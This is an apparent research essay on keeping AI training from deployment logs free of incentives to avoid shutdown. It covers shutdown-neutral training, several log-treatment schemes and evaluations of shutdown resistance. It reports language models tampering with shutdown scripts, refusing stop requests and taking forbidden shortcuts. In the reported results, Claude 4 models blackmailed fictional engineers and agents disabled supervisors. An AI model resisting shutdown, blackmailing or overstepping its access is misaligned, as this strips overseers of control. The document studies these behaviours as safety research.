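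Suppose an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4 in a long run. After the division, the best run of either length counts as 1. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the factor is 1 in the first run. In the second run, the factor is 0.95 if the agent repeats the first run's length and 1.05 if it switches to the other length.

Over 32 runs, an agent that always takes the long route collects 15.9, because the factor has fallen to 0.20 by the last run. An agent that picks either length at random with equal probability averages 32.7. Strict alternation would collect slightly more, 32.9, but an agent can't alternate if it can't remember its earlier runs. The agent still has to do well at whichever length it chooses, since taking the smaller coin on a long run would halve the reward. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses all lengths equally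 often and collects as much as possible at each.

The team may not know the maximum reward $m$. When the researchers left out the division by $m$, agents still chose between lengths fairly randomly, even when one length offered up to ten times as much reward as the other. The less likely length had a probability of at least about 11%.

Masking, reweighting and compensation try to stop rewarding a model for avoiding shutdown, but the model could still learn to avoid it elsewhere in training. DReST instead trains the model to vary the length of its trajectories. It suits policy-gradient methods but not standard Q-learning, which settles on one action in each state and so can't learn to choose at random.

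### Results in small agents and language models

The experiments use two measures. Neutrality, as a score, is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

$$-\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l)$$

With two trajectory lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the average share of the available reward that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

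Thornley and colleagues first trained agents that keep a table of action probabilities for a single grid. DReST raised neutrality from 0.20 to 0.99, while usefulness was 0.90, compared with 0.94 under an ordinary reward. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 with new layouts. They also fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered the best and worst short trajectories and the best and worst long ones, and the model answered it 32 times. The 500 test prompts used kinds of task absent from the training data.

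| Model | Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, PPO | Ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Small network, PPO | DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Small network, A2C | Ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Small network, A2C | DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | Before DReST | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | After DReST | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before DReST | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | After DReST | 1.00 | 1.00 |

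The small networks trained with DReST were more useful on new grids, although ordinary networks did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices reduce overfitting. The ordinary agents may also have faced a harder task, because they chose the same trajectory length every time in a given grid, and that may usually have been the longer one.

A harder test checked whether the language models would give up some of their score to influence when shutdown happened. Another 500 prompts each offered an option that made longer trajectories more likely. Like resisting in the paperclip example, this option raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length. The training prompts had involved only outcomes that were certain, so the test also checked whether the models had learned something more general than the training task.

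Qwen's mean probability of choosing to influence shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 after DReST training, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. More random answers can't explain this, because they would have moved both models' probabilities towards 0.5. But Llama overgeneralised and became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved the score at every length.

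A probability of 0.30 is still far from the zero that Neutrality requires. If the team always uses the model's most likely answer, Qwen would almost never influence shutdown, but if the team samples answers in proportion to their probability, Qwen would have about an 83% chance of doing so at least once in five such prompts. These were also multiple-choice questions about described situations, which are much easier to control than long runs with real tools.

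### What deployment logs can supply

DReST needs repeated runs of the same situation in which the model chooses the length. A deployment log usually contains one run of each request, and an operator decided when to stop it. The formula is also undefined on the warehouse logs, because it divides by the most an interrupted trip can earn, which is 0.

Applying the discount factor to logs whose runs earn reward as they go would be harmful. Suppose an operator has stopped 3 of the first 30 runs. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, stopped and not stopped, the factor for the next run is 3.5 if the operator stops it and 0.28 otherwise. Training would therefore push the model towards getting stopped half the time. An equal split is harmless in the experiments, where the choice of length has no purpose beyond training, but a deployed model would have to provoke shutdowns to reach it.

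Logs can, however, supply realistic starting points for new runs. Biyani and colleagues resumed 50 recorded developer sessions in a working coding tool, each from ten sampled points. The model under test didn't have to be the one that produced the recording. They used the method only to test models, but a training team could restore a logged session 32 times, let the model choose each time between an early and a late stop, and base the rewards on these new runs. This would take 32 runs for each situation and require an environment that the team can restore.

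### Batches with a fixed number of runs at each length

A comment on an online forum proposes a design that is easier to apply to logs. The team collects many runs, selects ten that ended in shutdown at each length, and adds up their rewards to score the batch. The number of runs at each length is fixed, so the model can't raise the score by making long runs more common. The comment also suggests selecting more runs at some lengths than at others to give those lengths more weight.

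Under Thornley's definition, trips in the warehouse example have two lengths, stopped and never stopped. Suppose the robot always goes outside and the team gives both groups of trips equal weight. To test the incentive, suppose also that the robot reduces its chance of being stopped almost to zero, but is still stopped on just enough trips to fill the batch.

| | Rain version | Fault version |
|---|---|---|
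| Average of stopped trips | 0 | 0 |
| Average of unstopped trips, switch working | 1 | 0.91 |
| Average of unstopped trips, switch almost disabled | 1 | 0.50 |
| Batch score, switch working | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Batch score, switch almost disabled | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Value of disabling the switch | 0 | −0.20 |

The design is neutral in the rain version. In the fault version, the unstopped group has the same selection bias that deletion causes. Disabling the switch would put the faulty trips back into that group and lower its average, so the robot gains by getting stopped when it has a fault.

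The result for rain also no longer holds if one batch mixes jobs. If the team uses the whole log, with its 500 sorting trips, the unstopped trips average 0.73. Without shutdowns, this group would include more outside trips and average 0.80, so the robot again has a reason to avoid being stopped. The team would need a separate group for each job, which is hard when almost every request in a log is different.

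For a task with a single reward at the end, comparing only trajectories of the same length has the same effect as masking. If the team uses a policy gradient and subtracts each group's own average, every stopped trip has an advantage of 0, and the completed trips move the weights in the same direction as they would under a mask whose baseline is the mean return of completed trips. The incentives are therefore also the same, at +0.13 in the rain version and −0.32 in the fault version.

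The method is more useful when rewards arrive during the task. A coding agent stopped after step 40 with six checks passed can get credit for doing better than another stopped at the same step with only two passed, whereas a mask would discard both runs.

If the log records faults, the team can correct the fault version by averaging faulty and sound trips separately and weighting the two averages equally, since half of all outside trips develop a fault. The unstopped outside trips then average 0.5, which is the correct value. But this is reweighting, so it also needs accurate records and some completed trips of every kind.

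### Making the good runs last longer

Thornley discusses the same bias theoretically and calls it "managing the news". In one example, an agent learns from a coin toss whether its prospects are good. After bad news, it always carries on and earns nothing more. After good news, an operator stops it 80% of the time, and otherwise it earns another 3. The agent can build a robot in advance that lowers the chance of being stopped after good news to 20%. This raises the average for long runs from 2.5 to 3.3 and leaves the average for short runs at 2, so a neutral agent builds the robot.

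Thornley doesn't expect this to matter much in practice, because the agent has to commit itself before it learns the result. Once it knows the result, it no longer has a reason to spend resources on resisting. Making a commitment also uses up resources, and if building the robot takes 1 unit, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ won't build it.

This reply is weaker for a model trained on batches of logs. The batch score applies to the whole policy, including what the model does after it discovers a fault. Training can therefore reinforce "get stopped if something goes wrong" without the model making any commitment. The effort required would still discourage elaborate schemes, but a faulty robot may need to do very little to attract the operator's attention.

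### Filling the batches

Training on equal numbers of runs at every length also wastes data. In the earlier example, with a 1% risk of a restart at each step, about 37% of hundred-step runs finish, but a batch with ten runs for each possible length would contain only ten finished runs out of 1,010. The team would need to collect about 2,700 runs to expect ten that stopped at the last step. It could group similar lengths together, but the longer runs in each group would then tend to have earned more, which brings back a small incentive to last longer.

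The weights also have to stay fixed between rounds. If the team sets them to match the share of stopped trips in each new log, the score becomes the ordinary average, and disabling the switch in the rain version is worth +0.5 again. The same happens if the robot disables the switch completely and the team replaces the missing stopped trips with completed ones.

### The cost to performance

Thorstad objects that agents trained this way give up too much performance, and compares them to a tax dodger who reasons that keeping the money is better whether or not jail follows. The dodger ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly does its best at each length but ignores that it could make its run longer. In a grid where the button gives access to more coins, it presses only half the time, however many coins there are. If the short route is worth 1 and the long one 100,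 it averages 50.5, and the loss grows without limit as the long route's value rises.

Thornley answers the charge of bad reasoning with a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect your car for $10. Refusing is a mistake because you would rather lose $10 than your windscreen. A neutral agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards, though it still loses the coins.

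Thornley argues that deployed agents rarely choose between fixed trajectory lengths. Usually every action leaves some chance of stopping early and some chance of stopping late, so a neutral agent can still invest for the long term. Suppose one action earns 1 immediately and another earns 3 a step later if the agent is still running. Neutrality+ with equal weights adds the rewards for the short and long trajectories, giving 1 + 1 = 2 for the first action and 0 + 3 = 3 for the second, so the agent chooses the second. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness leaves out the benefit of running longer, and they have not yet tested how much reward neutral agents collect overall.

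How much the model can still learn depends largely on how the team defines length. If the team groups runs by the number of steps they took, the model can't learn that a careful 100-step solution is better than a quick 10-step one. The model can still learn this if the team groups runs by when somebody stopped them, because all completed runs stay in one group. This grouping removes the reward for staying in operation longer, which is the incentive the team wants to eliminate.

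A neutral agent can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn a further $100 if nobody stops it. The chance of being stopped is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals, so working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. The neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether the trajectory is short or long. Thornley replies that people can stop this agent and retrain it to count theft as a loss. A training team can include that penalty from the start by labelling the conduct separately from the stop.

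Small chances of surviving a shutdown command create a related problem. Suppose an agent has received a command that works 99.9% of the time. It can save the user's files, which is worth 1 whether or not it is shut down, or continue a job, which is worth 3 but only if the command fails. If both outcomes of the command get equal weight, saving the files scores 2 and continuing scores 3, so the agent leaves the files unsaved for a 0.1% chance of finishing the job. Thornley's method lets designers give survival after a command very little weight. But the agent won't adjust the weights when the real probabilities change, so a poor choice could make it neglect either an orderly shutdown or its long-term work.

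Soares et al. and Hudson also raise the concern that an agent might create other agents that resist shutdown. POST alone doesn't rule this out. Thornley replies that the easiest agent to create is an exact copy, which would be neutral too, while a capable agent with different preferences would probably need its own training process, which people could watch for. This is less reassuring when an agent can call another company's model, which already exists and may never have been trained to be neutral.

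## Testing whether the incentive is gone

Every design for handling interrupted trajectories depends on something a team can get wrong, such as a stop probability, a value estimate or a rule for grouping runs. The team therefore has to test both its pipeline and the models trained with it. The table lists the checks in the order a team would run them.

| Stage | Check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Plant random stops in a copy of the log and compare the updates | Proposal |
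| Before training | Predict side effects from the data alone | Tried for other behaviours |
| During training | Track the stop rate by cause | Tried for length limits, a proposal for shutdowns |
| During training | Track the share of data excluded | Tried for cancelled and over-long runs |
| During training | Track the link between expected score and early ending | Proposal |
| After training | Test how the model responds to stop requests | Tried |
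| After training | Compare models trained with and without the treatment | Tried for length limits, a proposal for deployment logs |

### Planting stops before training

The team copies the log and picks some completed trajectories at random. It cuts each one at a random step, deletes the rest and records a maintenance stop. It then runs both versions of the log through the whole pipeline, including any refitting of the critic, but stops short of changing the model's weights. For each kind of action that came before a planted stop, it adds up the credit in the update, meaning each trajectory's weight times its advantage, and calculates

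$$D = \frac{\text{credit in the copy} - \text{credit in the original}}{\text{number of planted stops}}$$

A negative $D$ means that stops push the update away from the actions before them, which creates an incentive to avoid shutdown. A positive $D$ means there is an incentive to seek it. The team should plant few enough stops that the baseline hardly changes.

The table applies the test to completed outside trips in the fault version of the warehouse example.

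| Treatment | $D$ for sound trips | $D$ for faulty trips |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | −1 | 0 |
| Masking, baseline is the mean completed return | −0.29 | +0.71 |
| Compensation, faults recorded | 0 | 0 |
| Compensation at 0.91, faults not recorded | −0.09 | +0.91 |

The team has to calculate $D$ separately for sound and faulty trips, then weight each group by how often people really stop it. The real operator stops 45% of outside trips, all of them faulty, and a faulty trip gains 0.71 from a stop. The robot therefore gains 0.45 × 0.71, or 0.32 per outside trip, by being stopped, which agrees with the earlier value of −0.32 for disabling the switch. A single average would mislead the team. Sound trips make up 250 of the 275 completed outside trips, so random planting mostly picks sound trips, and the average $D$ for masking is −0.20, which wrongly suggests an incentive to avoid shutdown.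 Averaging over the whole log, including sorting, would be worse, because under this mask the result is always zero.

The groups should depend only on what the log recorded before the cut. The earlier coding agent has a 70% chance of passing its tests, so the correct reward for a stop is 0.7. If the team grouped runs by their final reward, failed runs would seem to gain 0.7 from a stop and successful ones to lose 0.3, although the agent had no incentive either way. But with this rule, the test can't find an incentive that comes from an unrecorded cause. In the last row of the table, for example, $D$ averages zero over all outside trips, and the team can't separate the two groups without the fault reading.

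When reweighting, the team has to include the probability of a planted stop in the stop model, so that the remaining trips get more weight. The team can also apply planted stops to the live metrics it uses to choose checkpoints. If the planted stops lower a checkpoint's score, selection penalises shutdown even when the training loss doesn't.

Wang and colleagues did something similar when they deleted the ends of complete hospital records to see how much a value estimate would change. Using the method on a training update, however, is still a proposal.

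Reading the log is no substitute for testing, because training data can change a model's behaviour in ways its content doesn't suggest. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,575 small datasets that do this. Many look like ordinary training data. The datasets induce eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets guessed the effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing.

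Automatic prediction may do better. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that summarises a dataset by running a model over it, then adds the summary to the model's internal activations while it answers test questions. The answers are used to predict what training would do. But the method works from the content of the data, so it would probably miss an incentive that comes from how the pipeline scores a stop.

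### What to watch during training

The team should count stops by cause, and per step as well as per run, because longer runs have more chances to be interrupted. If the team schedules random maintenance stops at 1% per step and the log shows 0.6%, either the log is missing some or the model is affecting them. The team should count stops separately for each kind of work, because the rain robot's overall stop rate falls when it goes indoors.

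The share of data excluded also needs to be broken down by reason and by kind of task. If a model learned to break its tool calls on hard tasks, as Cursor's did, the breakdown would show a rise in exclusions on those tasks. He et al. tracked the share of responses that hit a length limit, and so noticed that it rose under a mask.

Neither count reveals whether the model is getting the right runs stopped for its own benefit. For that, the team can fit

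$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \hat V$$

where $p$ is the stop probability at the next step and $\hat V$ is the run's expected score, taken from a critic that stays fixed between rounds. For random maintenance stops, $\beta$ should be close to zero. For stops by users it will usually be negative from the start, because people stop work that is going badly, so the warning sign is a change. Suppose half of all runs have good prospects and half have poor ones, and people stop 10% of each. If they later stop 5% of the good runs and 15% of the poor ones, the overall rate is still 10%, but the pattern is what masking would encourage.

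Supervisors who had become better at spotting failures would produce the same pattern. To check for this, the team can keep running the previous model on a random share of tasks under the same supervisors. If $\beta$ changes only for the new model, the change did not come from the supervisors.

### Comparing trained models

The most direct check after training is to compare two models trained from the same checkpoint on the same log, one with the treatment and one without. Comparing the treated model only with the checkpoint it started from isn't enough. In the sample that Ye and colleagues showed to researchers, 67% of the datasets increased shutdown resistance, including many built to induce something else. They think fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had previously answered with disclaimers. A team could easily mistake such a shift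 for an effect of its shutdown records.

Each version also needs several training runs, because some of the datasets in that collection did not have the same effect when training was repeated. A team needs about 2,300 independent trials per version to distinguish a 1% rate of resistance from a 2% rate with the usual statistical standards (5% significance, 80% power).

It helps to also run the test on a model that should fail it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models to argue that their continued operation is worth preserving, for instance because a shutdown would lose unfinished work. A separate model then scored them on 36 scenarios involving shutdown or replacement. If a team's test can't distinguish such a model from an ordinary one, a good result for the treated model is little evidence that the incentive is gone.

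### Stop requests in recorded work

ShutdownMod, a test by Biyani and colleagues, inserts stop requests into recorded runs. It is a good candidate for measuring compliance because a team can build it from its own logs. The model can check a request's digital signature, and it can stop, postpone or refuse. The 63,000 trials covered seven models and 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources, with six wordings of the request inserted at ten positions in the run.

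| Source of the runs | Non-compliance | Share of non-compliant responses that came after verification |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 0.8% | 25.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 3.6% | 11.4% |
| SWE-chat (recorded developer sessions) | 1.4% | 60.8% |

The averages combine very different rates across models and benchmarks. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7% of trials on Terminal-Bench but 0.9% on SWE-bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% everywhere. On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant models issued the next task command, so a team that counted only explicit refusals would miss most cases.

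Some failures may reflect confusion more than resistance. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses whose reasons the researchers could classify, the model agreed to stop but used the command for postponing. In another 25.8%, the model said the task came first. One model read a warning about its token budget as a reason to hurry and finish.

In earlier runs without the signature check, non-compliance was much higher for most models. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate was 47.5% and Fable 5's was 23.0%, compared with zero when Fable 5 could verify requests. Those two models were also the hardest to fool, with Qwen obeying none of the 32 fake requests hidden in files and query results and Fable 5 obeying one. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the fake requests and ignored only 4.0% of genuine ones. If the team measured only compliance, a treatment that makes a model stop for anybody would look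 like an improvement.

Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a stop would score as fully compliant. Training rewards this manipulation when being stopped carries a penalty that affects the gradient, so a team also needs tasks in which the model can affect whether a stop happens.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) includes some tasks of this kind. Agents could finish a job by an approved route or take a shortcut, which in several tasks meant tampering with shutdown or maintenance controls. Across ten models, agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. This isn't a rate of shutdown resistance, because it includes other shortcuts, such as using another team's cloud budget. Blocking the approved route raised the shortcut rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the model that success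 was critical had no comparable effect.

### Resistance during unfinished tasks

The best-known evidence that models tamper with a shutdown comes from *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026). As Thorstad describes it, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a message that using the command again would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

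Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2% of runs for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when explicitly told to comply even if this interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, rebuilt the experiment and argued that unclear instructions were the main cause. They used a stricter measure, counting any action other than immediately running the command as non-compliance. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 7% of the time with no advance instruction about shutdown and 84% of the time when told to allow it. When they also told the model that shutdown took precedence over all other instructions and that it should keep running the command, compliance rose to 100% of 1,000 runs. It stayed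 at 100% when they said the model would be wiped and replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs of each version.

In a further test, the shutdown order came after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models always complied. A general tendency to avoid shutdown should have led to noncompliance there too. Gemini's written reasoning suggests another explanation for the original result. In 89% of the cases where it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, that reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

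This is strong evidence that ambiguity explains much of the behaviour in this setting, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't test Grok 4, the model that resisted shutdown most, and they don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. One reader replied that a model may still reason that shutdown would stop it from finishing, but give more weight to a clear order. This objection matters for log training because a team wants to know whether training strengthened that tendency, and a clear instruction can hide it. The team should test with both clear and ambiguous instructions.

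### Why behaviour doesn't identify its source

A model might resist shutdown because of its pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

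Task training is another possible source. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed a stronger preference to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a related trend within a single training run of o3. The researchers changed what saved checkpoints believed about their grader's preferences, and later checkpoints more often followed those preferences over the wishes of users or developers. Such a model might avoid stops because it believed that graders dislike them, even if its own log contained no penalty for stopping.

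In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. They considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, the behaviour had carried over from other training, or safety training hadn't covered such situations and the models fell back on behaviour learned in pretraining. They favour the third explanation because the safety data at the time consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

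The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues argue that misalignment kept falling during reinforcement learning, but the run they describe used tasks aimed at harmlessness. Reinforcement learning on ordinary work, which is closer to training on deployment logs, might affect misalignment differently.

A team with a neutral pipeline could therefore get a model that resists shutdown because of an earlier training stage. A pipeline that isn't neutral can also produce a model that doesn't resist, like the rain robot that learned to stay indoors but still obeys every stop order. Safety training can also hide an incentive from a test. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of refusing temptations like those in their evaluation, its misalignment rate fell from 22% to 15%, and better-reasoned examples brought it down to about 3%. But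 training on examples so close to the test did not improve the model on other measures of misalignment. A team that trains on ShutdownMod's requests should expect that ShutdownMod will no longer work as a test for the incentive.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate these causes, a team could start from runs that nobody stopped, so that it knows how each one ended. It would then make three logs: one intact, one with stops added under a known rule, and one with the same stops after treatment. The team would train several copies of a model on each log, repeat this with starting models that had read different text about AI, and test every model with clear and ambiguous instructions.

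| Source of resistance | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Resistance differs between starting models but not between logs |
| Task training in general | Resistance rises by the same amount after training on any of the three logs |
| Ambiguous instructions | Resistance disappears when the instructions are clear |
| Cost of shutdown in the log | Resistance is higher after the untreated log than after the intact one |

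If the treatment works, the third log should give the same result as the first. The team needs every combination because the causes can interact. For example, a penalty in the log might strengthen a tendency from pretraining. The runs must include behaviour that makes stops more or less likely, such as reassuring progress reports, and the added stops must depend on that behaviour, or training has nothing to reinforce. The tests must give the model a chance to use the same behaviour.

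Four literature searches found no language-model experiment that trained on the same log with and without a shutdown treatment. The off-switch gridworlds compare learning algorithms on small agents, and the DReST experiments compare rewards on multiple-choice prompts. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes another small simulation, in which an agent could switch off a supervisor who interrupted its reward. In the versions labelled "STOP", the agent frequently switched off the supervisor in all five training runs, but it almost never did in the "correction" versions.
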